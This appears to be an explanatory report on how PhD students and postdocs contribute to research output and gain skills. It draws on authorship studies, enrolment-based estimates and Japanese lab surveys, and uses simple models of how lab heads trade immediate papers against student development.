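# Doctoral training as joint production of research output and human capital

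## What a research lab produces, and who gains from it

A PhD is the highest research degree. In the sciences, a student earns it by joining a research group, working there for several years and writing a dissertation on original results. Many scientists then take a postdoc, a fixed-term research job between the PhD and a permanent post. The principal investigator, or PI, is the scientist who heads the group, raises its money and usually supervises its trainees (the students and postdocs). In the fall of 2024, US universities had 312,148 doctoral students and 69,877 postdocs in science, engineering and health (National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, 2026, *Survey of Graduate Students and Postdoctorates in Science and Engineering*).

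Trainees learn to do research by doing research that their group needs. Their lab therefore produces papers now and, some years later, independent researchers. Economists call this joint production, in which one activity yields two outputs, as raising sheep yields wool and mutton. The lab's outputs are research results and human capital, meaning the skill, knowledge and judgement that raise what a person can produce later.

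### How a PhD and a postdoc work

In the United States, a PhD student finishes when a committee accepts the dissertation, rather than on a fixed date. A computer science PhD typically takes about six years, according to Parenthetically Speaking's *Getting a Computer Science PhD in the USA*, a guide by a professor at Brown University. By the end, the graduate should be able to think up a research project and carry it out alone.

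In lab sciences such as biology, students often join a programme before they find a lab. Georgetown's pharmacology programme admits nobody straight into a lab; students try out several before settling on a thesis advisor (Georgetown University, *Research Rotations*). First-year biomedical students at the University of California, San Francisco spend a quarter in each of three labs before they choose one (UCSF, *Rotations*). Responsibility for funding students also tends to shift from the programme to the lab. At the University of Oregon, neuroscience students' pay usually comes from a training grant or the dissertation lab in the second and third years, and from the lab or a teaching job in the fourth (University of Oregon, *Student Timeline and Funding*). The PI supervises students day to day, and a faculty committee checks their progress.

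Most machine learning students enrol in computer science departments, where their future supervisor often has a say in admitting them. A faculty committee oversees admissions, but professors in the applicant's area often read the file, and the decision can depend on current funding and which professors have room for a new student, according to the Computing Research Association's *How are PhD applications reviewed?*. Fewer programmes admit students to the department as a whole and match them with an advisor later, according to CS Guides' *How Applications are Evaluated*. The University of Virginia combines the two approaches, requiring a professor to champion the applicant but still letting the student rotate through other groups. In *My CS PhD*, a professor at the University of California, San Diego describes searching the applications for keywords from the lab's research area, for the professor's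 own name and for outstanding people in neighbouring areas. That department admitted 6% of its machine learning applicants, compared with 15% of its computer architecture applicants.

Supervision and money often come from the same person. To transfer into Georgia Tech's machine learning PhD from another Georgia Tech degree, a student must first secure a research assistantship of at least a year from the professor who will advise the thesis. Other departments spread the cost more widely. The University of Toronto's computer science department assigns each student a supervisor or research group and funds them through research and teaching assistantships, with 60 months guaranteed to those who come straight from a bachelor's degree, according to the university's *Doctor of Philosophy (PhD)* page.

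The postdoc is a looser arrangement. Ruiz Bravo and Olsen (2007), writing for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation, the two main US funders of academic science, defined it as a "temporary and defined period of mentored advanced training" for someone who already holds a doctorate. In practice, the PI usually recruits the postdoc to work on a grant the PI has already won, according to *The Disconnect Between the Ideal and Reality*, part of a 2014 report by the US National Academies. Postdocs keep the lab running, bring in techniques it lacks and often help train the students.

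Doctoral students meet far more postdocs in some fields than in others. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics counted 62,357 doctoral students and 20,234 postdocs in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2024, or about three students per postdoc. In computer and information sciences it counted 24,010 students and 1,042 postdocs, or about 23 students per postdoc. The counts are approximate because universities define postdocs differently, but differences in definition can't explain a gap this large. A machine learning student has far fewer postdocs to learn from and depends more on the PI and older students.

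Trainees and their PI co-author papers. In the life sciences, the person who did most of the work is normally listed first and the PI last. Machine learning papers mostly follow the same custom, though many mark two or more people as equal first authors. The same paper is therefore a credential for the trainee and output for the PI. A PI who wants papers also needs trainees. Conti and Liu, in *The (Changing) Knowledge Production Function*, describe university labs as largely populated by graduate students and postdocs.

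### Three ways to pay a trainee

Most of the money that supports trainees' research arrives in one of these forms:

- A fellowship is funding that a named student or postdoc wins, and it does not tie the holder to a PI's project.
- A research assistantship is student funding that a PI pays out of a project grant in return for work on that project.
- A training grant is funding that a department or programme wins, and the department or programme then picks the trainees and runs their training.

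Many students also teach for their pay. Among people who received US doctorates in 2024, across all fields, 20.4% named teaching assistantships as their main source of support and 36.1% named research assistantships or traineeships (positions funded by training grants), according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients' primary source of financial support*.

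Universities do not always use these labels as defined. Parenthetically Speaking warns applicants that universities sometimes label one kind of funding as another, and advises them to ask what they will owe in return. Official statisticians face the same problem because universities differ in how they distinguish fellowships from traineeships. Comparing "fellows" with "assistants" therefore requires first checking who chose the student and who chose the project.

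### One student-year

A hypothetical second-year student in a machine learning group can run other people's code in September but has never designed an experiment. Her PI suggests testing whether a published method for spotting false answers from a language model still works on newer models. By December her results look superb, but in January she discovers that this is because some of the test questions had leaked into the data she used to tune the method. She throws away two months of results, writes a check for leaks, reruns everything and gets a weaker answer that she can defend. She and the PI write it up in the spring, and a conference accepts the paper in August.

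The year produced a paper. It also taught the student to distrust results that look too good and to test for one common way of fooling herself, and she could now plan her next experiment with less help. Nobody could split her stipend between the paper and her training in a principled way, because the two ruined months were part of the work of producing the paper and also the time when she learned the most.

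The proportions can vary, though, which is where the sheep comparison gives out. The PI could have handed her a finished experimental set-up with the leak already fixed and asked her only to run it. The paper would have come sooner and she would have learned less. (How PIs choose projects with this in mind is a subject of its own, and a later section takes it up.)

The outputs also feed each other. Freitas and Macho-Stadler (2014), in *On the joint production of research and training*, put this into a small model. A senior scientist has a fixed amount of time and divides it between her own research, *r*, and guidance of a junior scientist, *g*. The junior's final capability is

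*q* = *a* × *g*

where *a* is the junior's innate ability. The value of the project is

*v* = (*α* + *δq*) × *r*

where *α* is how productive the senior's own research time is and *δ* is how much a capable junior adds to it. The junior's capability *q* is a product of the training and at the same time an input to the paper. An hour of guidance costs the senior scientist an hour of research, but it raises what each of her remaining research hours yields.

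In the model, juniors make no decisions, and those who get no guidance end up with no capability. This crude simplification matters here because students presumably learn plenty on their own, as when the invented student found the leak.

### The value of a trainee-year

The accounting behind the rest of the subject fits on one line:

value of a trainee-year = research produced now + later research made possible by the training − cost

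or, in symbols, *N* + *L* − *C*. Here *N* is the worth of the research that the trainee adds to the lab's output this year. *L* is the worth of the extra research that she will do in later years because of what she learned in this one. *C* covers her stipend and tuition, the computing or lab supplies that she uses, and the hours that the PI spends on her. All of them have to be in the same unit, which could be dollars or anything else in which a funder is willing to make trades.

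*N* is hard to measure because a paper's worth may take years to become clear. *L* is much harder, because it depends on future work and on whether the student stays in research at all. If she leaves to become a trader, the training adds nothing to *L*, however much the PhD raised her salary. *L* is about right for a funder who wants particular research problems solved, but someone who cares about skills in the whole economy would want a broader term.

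### Who gets which part

The PI collects much of the private benefit from *N*. Papers help the PI win the next grant and count towards tenure, promotion and standing among peers. According to the National Academies, a postdoc also gives the PI skilled labour at low cost and frees the PI's time for teaching, fundraising and administration.

The PI's share of *L* is much smaller. Once a graduate leaves, she takes her skill with her, and her old supervisor's name does not go on her later papers. Freitas and Macho-Stadler write the senior scientist's payoff as

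*u* = *v* + *βq*

so that the project's value counts in full and the junior's capability counts only with a weight *β*. That weight stands for the satisfaction of passing on knowledge and for the reputation that comes from former students who do well. Some PIs surely care a great deal about both. But nothing in the payoff makes *β* match what the junior's skill is worth to everyone else.

The trainee gains a degree, papers with her name on them, contacts, and skills she can take to any employer. She pays for part of this in forgone wages. Parenthetically Speaking estimates that a US computer science doctoral student could expect roughly $30,000 before tax for the academic year in 2022. Most people who can get into such a programme could earn far more in a software job.

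Much of the remaining benefit goes to people who had no part in the training. A graduate's later employers gain whatever her work is worth to them beyond her salary. The public gains from results that anyone can read and build on, both those she published as a student and those she publishes later.

Few of the beneficiaries offer to pay because the benefits are spread so widely. *Graduate Education Funding*, from the Association of American Universities, argues that the US federal government has to make up the shortfall, because state governments hesitate to support doctoral students who may move away and companies hesitate to support students who may join a competitor. This conclusion suits the association, whose member universities depend partly on federal money. Still, the reasoning seems sound for any skill that is worth as much elsewhere as it is to whoever paid for it. It is weaker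 where the payer has a good chance of keeping the trainee. According to the National Academies, private companies and national laboratories often use a postdoc as an extended evaluation of a possible employee, and many of them hire their own postdocs afterwards.

### Selection, training and the counterfactual

Estimating *L* requires working out how much of a graduate's later success the training caused. Looking only at what graduates of a good lab go on to do gives the wrong answer.

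Suppose that graduates of a famous lab publish 12 papers each, on average, in the ten years after the PhD, and that graduates of an ordinary lab publish 7. The gap is 5 papers. Now suppose that one could rerun history, send the famous lab's students to the ordinary lab instead, and find that they publish 10. Then:

- 10 − 7 = 3 papers are a selection effect, a difference that arises because stronger people chose the famous lab or because it chose them;
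- 12 − 10 = 2 papers are a training effect, a difference that the training itself caused.

Anyone who credited the lab with the whole gap would overstate its training by a factor of two and a half.

The 10 in this example is the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the lab. Nobody observes it, because each student trains only once. Researchers have to approximate it, for instance by comparing otherwise similar applicants who fell just above and just below the cutoff for an award. Admissions make the problem worse, because the few people a professor picks from a large pool for their promise would probably have done well in many places.

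A funder also needs to consider what would have happened without the grant. Suppose it pays for one of the famous lab's students, whom the PI would otherwise have kept on with other money. She publishes 12 papers either way, so the grant's effect on her is zero, even though the lab's training effect on her is still 2 papers. The grant may still have done some good, since the PI can spend the freed money on another student. To measure that benefit, the funder would have to evaluate the other student, who does not appear in the grant report.

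The same caution applies to *N*, because if the PI would have filled the student's place with someone nearly as good, most of this year's paper would have existed anyway.

### Buying papers or buying people

Funders of AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, also pay for PhDs. A funder can see a grant as a way to buy research on a problem it worries about, or as a way to add a capable researcher to a small field. These two views can lead it to rank the same two grants in opposite orders.

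Suppose two grants each cost $90,000 a year. Grant A puts a student on a PI's nearly finished project and yields research worth $100,000 to the funder now and $20,000 later. Grant B supports a student with an untested question and a PI who has time to teach, and it yields $50,000 now and $120,000 later. Assume these figures are net of what would have happened anyway. A funder who values only the immediate research would prefer A, and one who values only the training would prefer B. If both outputs are counted, A is worth $30,000 after costs and B is worth $80,000.

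A funder that renews grants based on publication lists can end up paying for papers without having decided to. It rewards A and will hardly notice what B produced, because most of B's value arrives after the grant has ended. But that delay is a real drawback if AI systems may soon do most research work. A funder who counted later research at a quarter of its full value for that reason would value A at $15,000 and B at a loss of $10,000.

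## How much of science PhD students and postdocs produce

To value the research that a trainee adds this year (the *N* of the previous section), a funder has to know how much of a lab's output comes from its trainees. Most of the evidence comes from studies that take a set of papers and count the authors who were students or postdocs at the time. These counts show who took part, but not how much of the research would not have been done without the trainees. That amount is closer to what *N* means, and estimating it takes a different kind of study.

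### The Quebec count

In *On the shoulders of students?*, Larivière counted the papers of Quebec's doctoral students. The province's education ministry gave him the names of all 27,393 people enrolled in doctoral programmes at its universities at some point between 2000 and 2007. He then searched for those names on papers with at least one Quebec address in the Web of Science, a database of journal articles.

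Larivière matched students to papers using a database that held only authors' initials, so a student could share an entry with several other researchers. The first pass produced 313,367 student-paper pairs. He removed the false ones, partly by hand and partly with an algorithm based on how professors' departments line up with the subjects they publish in, which left 31,738, about one in ten. He counted a paper as a student's if at least one author was in a Quebec PhD programme in the year of publication or the year before.

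| Field | University papers with a student author | Students with at least one paper | How much likelier professors were to have one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health sciences | about 30% | 63% | 1.1 times |
| Natural sciences and engineering | about 30% | 40% | 2.0 times |
| Social sciences | 19% | about 10% | 3.8 times |
| Arts and humanities | 13% | about 4% | 7.4 times |

Larivière concludes that students contributed to "about a third" of the province's output. That seems a little high, since their share isn't much above 30% in any field.

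The last column of the table is a check on the database, which covers books and French-language articles poorly. Poor coverage would hide professors' work as well as students', but the gap between the two groups also widens towards the humanities, so students there do take less part in publishing. Larivière gives several reasons: science theses often consist of a series of articles, while a humanities thesis is closer to a book; science students work in a team, on other people's projects as well as their own; and senior scientists more readily list junior colleagues as authors.

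After adjusting for discipline and year, Larivière found that Quebec papers with student authors were cited less than other Quebec papers in health, social sciences and humanities, but more in natural sciences and engineering. He suggests that empirical work rewards technical skill and curiosity, which students have, while theoretical work needs wide reading, which comes with age. This doesn't explain the health sciences well, because medical research is heavily empirical and student papers are cited less there too. Differences in paper type and team size could also explain the results. His adjustment does not separate research articles from reviews, which tend to be cited more and which senior researchers presumably write more often. In natural sciences and engineering, student papers also averaged more than 34 authors, against 23 for other papers, mainly because of physics, and papers from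 big collaborations tend to be cited more regardless of who takes part.

Students who published were also more likely to finish. Among the 6,596 who started between 2000 and 2002, those who had completed the degree by the end of 2007 had published more than those who hadn't finished, in every field. Among 2,319 who graduated in 2003 or 2004, those who published more papers as students generally published more afterward, though the pattern was less clear in the social sciences and humanities.

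Larivière attributes this to involving students in research early, but concedes that he cannot establish which causes which. A selection effect would produce the same pattern, since able students both publish and finish. Part of the link with completion may also be almost automatic, because a student whose thesis is a set of articles has to write articles to graduate, and one who drops out after two years has had less time to write any. Larivière notes that the gap is just as large in fields where few theses take that form, which answers the first point but not the second. The figures on later output are also incomplete, because he could only trace papers with a Quebec address. A graduate who took a postdoc in Boston and published well there would mostly look inactive.

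### Ten papers and three student shares

Larivière used whole counting, in which a paper counts fully as a student paper if at least one author is a student. Fractional counting divides credit for each paper equally among its authors, while first-author counting assigns all the credit to the first author.

Suppose a department publishes ten papers in a year. Two have two authors each, a student listed first and her PI. Four have ten authors each, with a postdoc first and one student in the middle. The other four have no student author.

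| Method | Two papers by a student and her PI | Four papers with ten authors | Four papers without a student | Student share of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting | 2 | 4 | 0 | 60% |
| Fractional counting | 2 × 1/2 = 1 | 4 × 1/10 = 0.4 | 0 | 14% |
| First-author counting | 2 | 0 | 0 | 20% |

Each of these counting methods is defensible, but each can misstate how much work students did. Whole counting shows how many papers students contributed to, but it overstates the work of anyone who appears on long author lists. Fractional counting gives the student on a two-author paper half the credit, even if she did nearly everything and the PI commented on drafts. First-author counting is about right in that case, but it gives no credit to a student who spent three months running experiments for someone else's paper.

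Larivière's result shows that students had some part in about three papers in ten, but not that they did three-tenths of the research. Dividing the credit for each paper among its authors would almost certainly give students a much smaller share in the sciences, because their papers have so many authors. Across all fields, Quebec papers with a student author averaged 18.9 authors, and those without averaged 9.8. Physics accounts for most of that difference, but student papers had longer author lists in the other fields too.

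The same thing happens with real data on the journal *Science*. Black and Stephan (2010), in *The Economics of University Science and the Role of Foreign Graduate Students*, took six months of articles from 2007 and 2008 and kept the 159 whose last author worked at a US university. They then searched lab web pages to find out what job each US author held. Among the 133 papers with fewer than ten authors:

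- 86.5% had at least one student or postdoc as an author;
- 45.6% of the US authors whose position they could find were students, postdocs or recent alumni of the lab.

Trainees made up 75% of first authors across all the papers. The three figures differ considerably, though all come from one journal over the same six months, and they could be used selectively to argue that trainees do most of science or less than half of it. The first-author figure is probably the best guide to who did most of the work.

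Black and Stephan's figures also combine students and postdocs, and many people quote them that way. Of the 136 first authors whose position they knew, 57 were postdocs and 41 were graduate students (four more were one or the other). Graduate students were therefore first authors on about 30% of these papers. The postdoc number is probably a bit low, because some postdocs hold titles that make them look like staff scientists.

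Trainee authorship varied by field. All 42 of the shorter papers in biochemistry, genetics, chemistry and nanotechnology had a trainee among the authors, while three of the 13 in earth sciences and both of the astronomy papers had none. *Science* is also very selective, and its authors come disproportionately from rich universities with large labs, so papers in an ordinary journal might have a different mix of authors.

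### Students and postdocs in one biology department

Lab rosters show who does what better than author lists do, because they include the people who never publish. MIT's Department of Biology printed rosters with everyone's name and job in its annual reports until 2000, and Conti and Liu matched them by hand to the papers of each lab head. Their main analysis covers 991 graduate students and 2,427 postdocs from 1970 to 2000.

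The average lab had five postdocs, three graduate students and two technicians. Labs grew over the period, mainly by adding postdocs, and their average output rose from four papers a year in the 1970s to six in the 1990s. About 35% of the trainees published nothing while in the lab. Those who did publish averaged about three papers, whether they were students or postdocs.

Students and postdocs had similar totals, but postdocs published faster. If 65% of trainees average three papers and the rest have none, the overall average is about two. Most students took five to seven years and most postdocs stayed for two to four, so a typical student co-authored roughly a third of a paper per year and a typical postdoc about two-thirds. In a lab with five postdocs and three students, postdocs would then have about three-quarters of the trainees' authorships. This estimate is crude, but it agrees with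 a later and fuller analysis, *Bringing the lab back in*, in which Conti and Liu (2015) found that postdocs accounted for the large majority of the department's publications.

That later analysis is more favorable to graduate students when it comes to breakthrough papers, to which they contributed as much as postdocs who had won their own outside funding. This is a demanding comparison, because those postdocs had already been selected through a competition. Technicians, who are rarely mentioned in discussions of research output, were also key contributors to breakthroughs. A funder who cares mainly about a few important results would be wrong to rank these groups by the number of papers they write.

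The department was also exceptional, with work in this period leading to six Nobel prizes, and Conti and Liu doubt that the findings extend far beyond elite North American labs. The mix of people certainly differs elsewhere. Black and Stephan cite an earlier survey of 415 labs linked to a nanotechnology centre, mostly in engineering, chemistry and physics, where graduate students made up half of the average lab's twelve technical staff and postdocs only 16%. Students in labs like those must do much of the work that postdocs did at MIT.

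In a study of lab size covered by The Scientist, researchers at the University of Sussex also found that postdocs were three times as productive as PhD students, and that PIs were five times as productive as the average member of their lab. The figure for PIs can't be taken at face value because it is based on authorship, and in lab science the PI's name goes on nearly everything the lab publishes. (At MIT, Conti and Liu found that lab members very rarely published without the PI.) If a PI has ten trainees who each write one paper a year, the PI is credited with ten papers and appears ten times as productive as any of them, even after spending the whole year on grant applications. The Sussex researchers also found that output rose linearly with group size, but that, measured by citations and journal prestige, adding members stopped helping somewhere between 10 and 15 people.

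Black and Stephan put the yearly cost of one more graduate student at about $37,000, including tuition, and of one more postdoc at about $52,000, or 1.4 times as much, at the rates of the time. If a postdoc publishes even twice as fast as a student, a PI pays less per paper by hiring postdocs. This comparison leaves out *L*, the later research that the training makes possible, and a student usually has more left to learn.

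### What is lost when a student goes

An economist would want to know a student's marginal contribution, which is the difference between what a department produces with her and what it would produce without her, but author lists don't show this.

Suppose one student left the imaginary department. If she was a middle author on the four ten-author papers, all four would probably still appear, perhaps a few weeks later, and whole counting would have badly overstated her contribution. But if she also kept the lab's analysis software running and was left off the papers that used it, her departure could delay most of the lab's work, and every method of counting authors would have understated her contribution.

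Comparing enrolment with output across departments would credit students with some of their professors' papers, because a department that hires a brilliant professor will publish more and also attract more students. Stuen, Mobarak and Maskus (2010), in *Skilled Immigration and Innovation*, avoided this problem by using changes in enrolment whose causes had nothing to do with how well a particular department was doing. For example, China lifted its restrictions on study in the United States in 1984 and reimposed some of them in 1989.

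Such a shock affects some departments more than others. Suppose that department A has long recruited from China and department B hasn't, and that when China opens up, A gains ten students and B gains one. Over the next few years, A publishes 12 more papers a year than its earlier trend predicted, and B publishes 3 more. A therefore gained nine more students than B and nine more papers a year, which gives an estimate of one paper a year per student. Anything that raised output in both departments by the same amount, such as a larger federal research budget, drops out of the comparison. This is the idea behind an instrumental variable, an outside event that changes the supposed cause (here, enrolment) and affects the outcome only through that cause.

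Stuen and his colleagues did this for 2,300 science and engineering departments at 100 US universities. The version they published in 2012 and summarised for VoxEU used data from 1973 to 1998 and more than three million articles. Their shocks included income swings in the students' home regions, limits on emigration and, for American students, unemployment. They also adjusted for each department's research spending. They estimated that one more international student added 0.97 papers a year to the department's output and one more American student added 0.84, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

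The exact figures deserve some caution because they changed between versions. In 2010 the range for a foreign student was 0.5 to 1.7 papers, and the three economists reported that foreign students contributed significantly more than Americans, mainly because of the diversity of their home regions. In the later VoxEU summary, the gap between foreign and American students had disappeared, and the economists no longer made a causal claim about diversity. Both versions found that extra students bring extra papers.

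The estimates are also surprisingly large. The average department had 46.8 students and published 44.1 papers a year, or 0.94 per student, and an additional student added about as many papers as that average. If every student added as many papers as the two estimates imply, students would account for 39 to 45 papers a year, leaving little or nothing for the professors and postdocs.

When a paper needs both a professor with an idea and a student to carry it out, taking away either one loses the whole paper. Each then has a marginal contribution of one paper, and the two add up to more than the single paper that exists. So marginal contributions can't be used to divide credit, and it would be a misreading to say that students produce 90% of academic science.

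Postdocs may account for some of the 0.97. When China let its students leave, it presumably became easier for Chinese postdocs to leave too, and they would have gone to many of the same departments. The adjustments listed in the VoxEU summary include research spending but not the number of postdocs. The MIT data make this explanation more plausible, since the average student there was an author on only about a third of a paper per year. Biology papers may take more work than papers in other fields, but the gap is wide. An extra student seems to have raised output by a good deal, though perhaps by less than one paper a year.

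How much an extra student adds also depends on who the student is. Stuen and his colleagues separated shocks that changed whether families could afford to send someone abroad from shocks unrelated to money. Students who came because of the non-financial shocks added about twice as many papers. This is probably because a rise in income at home brings in weaker applicants who can pay their own way, while students on scholarships have had to compete for them.

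### Computer science and machine learning

These studies provide limited evidence about machine learning. Larivière counted journal articles, and he warns that computer scientists publish more of their work in conference proceedings. The enrolment estimates are also based on journals, and they stop in 1998. Black and Stephan's list of fields does not include computer science.

Counting only journal articles can miss many students who have produced research. In 1996 Nettles and Millett asked more than 9,000 US doctoral students what they had published, and Larivière reports the answers by field. In engineering, 66% had some research output when conference papers and book chapters were included, but only 47% had a journal article. A journal count would have missed nearly three in ten of the engineering students who had produced something. It would miss far more in machine learning, where the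 main outlets are conferences.

The MIT result that postdocs wrote most of the papers can't hold in computer science either, because the field has so few postdocs. In university groups, students usually lead the projects that a postdoc would lead in a biology lab, which is why so many machine learning papers from universities list a student first and a professor last. Finding out how many do would require counting them, because the number can't be inferred from studies of other fields.

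Whole counting would be nearly useless for measuring how much students produce. If every paper from a group is written by three students, the PI and a collaborator from another university, and a student is always first author, students get 100% of the papers by whole counting or first authorship and 60% by fractional counting. Whole counting would still give students 100% if the outside collaborator led every project and the students only helped.

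Equal first authorship complicates counts of first authors in this field. If a student and a company engineer share first authorship and the engineer's name is printed first, a simple count gives the student no credit. Giving each of them half would be better. A counter would also need to know who was enrolled when, as Larivière did, because a student who writes a paper during a summer at a company may list only the company's address.

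None of this would show a machine learning student's marginal contribution, which depends heavily on when she leaves. A student who declines her offer in April is usually easy to replace, but one who quits in the middle of her third year leaves a half-finished project that nobody else in the group fully understands.

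## How lab heads choose between safe output and student development

How much a student adds to a lab's output depends partly on what the lab head gives her to do. She could take the obvious next step from the lab's last paper, using methods the lab already has, and probably finish on schedule. Or she could pursue a question of her own that nobody in the lab knows how to answer. She will usually produce less over the next year or two if she pursues her own question, but she will probably learn more.

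### A model of the choice

Suppose that a PI can offer a student either kind of project, that both cost the same, and that they yield these amounts of research in some common unit:

| Project | Research now | Later research, through the student's skill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Exploratory | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

A funder who values both outputs equally should want the exploratory project. The PI, though, gets full credit for what the lab publishes now and captures only a share, *s*, of what the student goes on to do. The exploratory project is worth more to the PI only if

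0.6 + 0.8*s* > 1.0 + 0.1*s*

which means that *s* has to exceed 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. The 0.4 is the research that the PI gives up now, and the 0.7 is the extra research that the student will do later. A PI who captures a fifth of the later research values the safe project at 1.02 and the exploratory one at 0.76. The PI picks the safe one, and the total is 0.3 units lower than it could have been.

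In reality, the PI doesn't capture all the value of present research either. If the PI captured only 80% of it, the threshold would fall to 0.46, because the choice depends on the relative size of the two shares.

The yields are also averages, so the exploratory project's 0.6 might be 1.2 half of the time and nothing the other half. A student with one dissertation to write can't spread this risk, but lab heads can by running several projects at once, some ambitious and others less novel but likely to work, as Shibayama, Baba and Walsh (2013) describe in *Adaptating Organization in Science*.

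### What raises or lowers the PI's share

A PI can benefit from a student's later research in several ways. Suppose the student does a quarter of that research before she graduates, while the PI's name still goes on her papers. Papers the two write together after she leaves give the PI another 10% of the total, and the reputation for having trained her is worth a further 5%. Then *s* is 0.40, and the PI picks the safe project, which is worth 1.04, over the exploratory one, which is worth 0.92. If they collaborate closely after she graduates and the joint papers are worth 30% instead of 10%, *s* rises to 0.60 and the exploratory project is worth slightly more, at 1.08 against 1.06.

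The share of a student's later research that the PI takes into account, *s*, shrinks as graduation approaches, because less of that research will happen in the lab. Concern for the student raises it. A PI who cared about the student's later work as much as the lab's own would have an *s* of 1, and would always pick the project with the larger total value, counting both the lab's output and the student's later work.

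The length of the grant matters because the PI needs results to show when it comes up for renewal. Suppose results published before renewal are worth 1.5 times as much to the PI as they otherwise would be. The safe project's lead in present research is then worth 0.6 instead of 0.4, and the threshold rises to 0.86. If early results were worth more than 1.75 times as much, even a PI who captured all the later research would choose the safe project. A longer grant postpones the deadline and gives the student time to use her new skill before it arrives.

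### How much students decide

The exploratory project in this example combines autonomy and exploration, but one can occur without the other. Autonomy is how much the student, rather than the PI, decides what to study and how. Exploration is how unfamiliar the topic is. A PI can assign a student a very unfamiliar topic, which gives her exploration without autonomy, and a student with complete freedom may choose a question closely related to the PI's last paper.

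Most biology PhD students in Japan seem to have little say in planning research. In 2010, Shibayama and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 900 heads of Japanese biology labs, and 396 replied. They analysed the 309 labs that had at least one PhD student and at least one junior researcher (a postdoc, lecturer or assistant professor). In about 60% of these labs, neither group took a leading role in planning. In about 20% only the junior researchers did, and in another 20% both groups did. Many of the lab heads they interviewed described two kinds of lab, one that treats junior members like factory workers and one that trains them as future researchers.

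Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama (2021), in *Early career training and development of academic independence*, surveyed 188 Japanese life scientists who had earned their PhDs between 1995 and 2011 and now supervised students. During their PhDs, 46% recalled having major responsibility for choosing their subject and 68% for forming hypotheses. These figures may overstate the freedom of a typical PhD student, because people who become supervisors were probably stronger students than average. The respondents also reported having had much more responsibility than their current students have, which Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama attribute to bias in how people see their own past.

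### What autonomy costs, and who pays

The most direct evidence on how lab heads make this choice comes from Shibayama (2019), *Sustainable development of science and scientists*, a study of 162 professors and 791 of their PhD students in Japanese life science labs. Students with more autonomy performed worse in the short term but better in the long term. The short-term loss also hurt their supervisors, who generally did not benefit from the long-term improvement. Shibayama concludes that supervisors therefore have a reason to keep students' autonomy low.

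In the model, autonomy lowers research output now and raises it later, and *s* is usually small. Whether supervisors choose badly also depends on the size of these effects. If the exploratory project yielded only 0.4 units later instead of 0.8, its total would be 1.0, and a supervisor who picked the safe project would be making the right choice for everyone.

Autonomy for postdocs seems to have a different effect. Shibayama and colleagues scored the part each group of members played in each task in the 309 labs as none, supporting or leading, and compared the scores with citations per staff member. Each step up in the junior members' role in planning was associated with roughly 50% more citations in basic labs, which aim at general understanding, and roughly 40% more in applied labs, which aim at practical problems. In applied labs, the association held for citations but not for the number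 of papers.

This appears to contradict what Shibayama found in 2019, perhaps because "junior members" included postdocs and assistant professors as well as students. When Shibayama and colleagues separated students from the other junior researchers, labs where only the junior researchers led the planning did better than labs where neither group did. The advantage was slightly smaller where PhD students led too, especially in basic research. One lab head recalled a PhD student who clung to an unpromising idea until later publications proved it wrong. In applied labs, the advantage was larger when PhD students also led, perhaps because people learn to plan applied research faster.

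A PI can benefit immediately from giving a postdoc autonomy, but the benefits of giving it to a student may take years to appear, and most will go to someone else. In machine learning, where most groups have few or no postdocs, the PI has to choose between planning the work alone and letting a student learn to plan it.

### Dividing tasks by rank

A PI also has to decide who runs the experiments and who writes the papers. Shibayama, Baba and Walsh (2015), in *Organizational design of University laboratories*, found that labs were more productive in basic research when people of different ranks shared the same tasks, and in applied research when each rank had its own tasks.

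The contrast between basic and applied labs was sharpest when lab heads still ran experiments. In the 2013 discussion paper, whose estimates may have changed somewhat before publication, each step up in the lab head's role in doing experiments and analysing data went with about 60% more citations per staff member in basic labs and about a third fewer in applied labs. A lab head who takes part in experiments can spot a mistake before a student loses a month to it, and can recognise an odd result as a discovery. This help matters less when the plan is fixed in advance, and the lab head could have spent the time on other work.

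These categories are rough. Shibayama and colleagues counted a lab as basic only if its head chose "mostly basic" on a five-point scale, so the applied group included lab heads who considered their work more basic than applied. A machine learning group is hard to place. Its goal may be practical, but if its plans change every week as results come in, it probably has more in common with the basic labs.

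In basic labs, the conflict between output and training is clearest in writing. Papers there were cited more when the lab head did more of the writing and junior members did less, although the statistical evidence was fairly weak. A lab head who acted on that result would get better papers but graduate students who had hardly written one. Experienced lab heads tended to hand over more of the writing anyway, which Shibayama and colleagues attribute to their more secure positions. A young lab head facing a tenure decision or a grant renewal is less able to do so.

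### Students who leave the supervisor's topic

Shibayama found that supervisors can sometimes offset what they lose from giving students autonomy, either through the students' labour or, in the long run, through the reputation that former students bring them. But this typically happened when the students had explored little, and those students later did less original work.

Suppose the model also includes a project in which the student chooses her own question but stays close to the PI's field. It yields 0.7 now and 0.7 later, for a total of 1.4, the same as the distant topic. Suppose also that the PI captures 60% of the student's later research if she stays close, through joint papers and a shared reputation, but only 20% if she chooses the distant topic. The nearby project is then worth 1.12 to the PI, the safe project, which also stays in the PI's field, 1.06, and the distant one 0.76.

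The PI chooses the nearby project, and the student gets her autonomy. Neither has much reason to object. But if every lab does this, new researchers will concentrate on the questions their supervisors already study, and the totals in the example leave out the value of having researchers work on different questions. Rewarding PIs for their former students' success could make this worse if the students who bring them the most reward are those who stayed close to their supervisors' work.

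Evidence from the United States also suggests that supervisors are worse off when their students explore. Woo and Shibayama, in *Reproduction of Scientists*, linked dissertation records for 17,011 US supervisors and 78,102 of their students to data on publications. They used a language model to turn each dissertation's title and abstract, and the titles of the supervisor's papers, into vectors, lists of numbers that lie close together when texts cover similar subjects. The distance between them measured how far the student had moved from the supervisor's work. They left out papers the two had written together.

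Supervisors whose students explored further from the supervisor's own research published less over their careers, even after adjusting for field, number of students and several other differences. The students also published slightly less, but this association was much weaker. Student exploration had no overall association with the number of a supervisor's students who became supervisors themselves.

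For supervisors with more than about four students, the combined papers of supervisors and students covered a wider range of topics when the students had explored more. For those with fewer students, more exploration was associated with a narrower range. In small groups it was also associated with lower output by the students themselves, perhaps because they had fewer fellow students to work with once they had moved beyond the supervisor's expertise.

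Exploration looked better in fields where topics changed quickly. Students there were less likely to leave research early if their supervisors allowed more exploration, and there was weak evidence that they were also more likely to become supervisors. Machine learning is presumably one of these fields, so its students may gain more from leaving their supervisor's topic than students in slow-moving fields.

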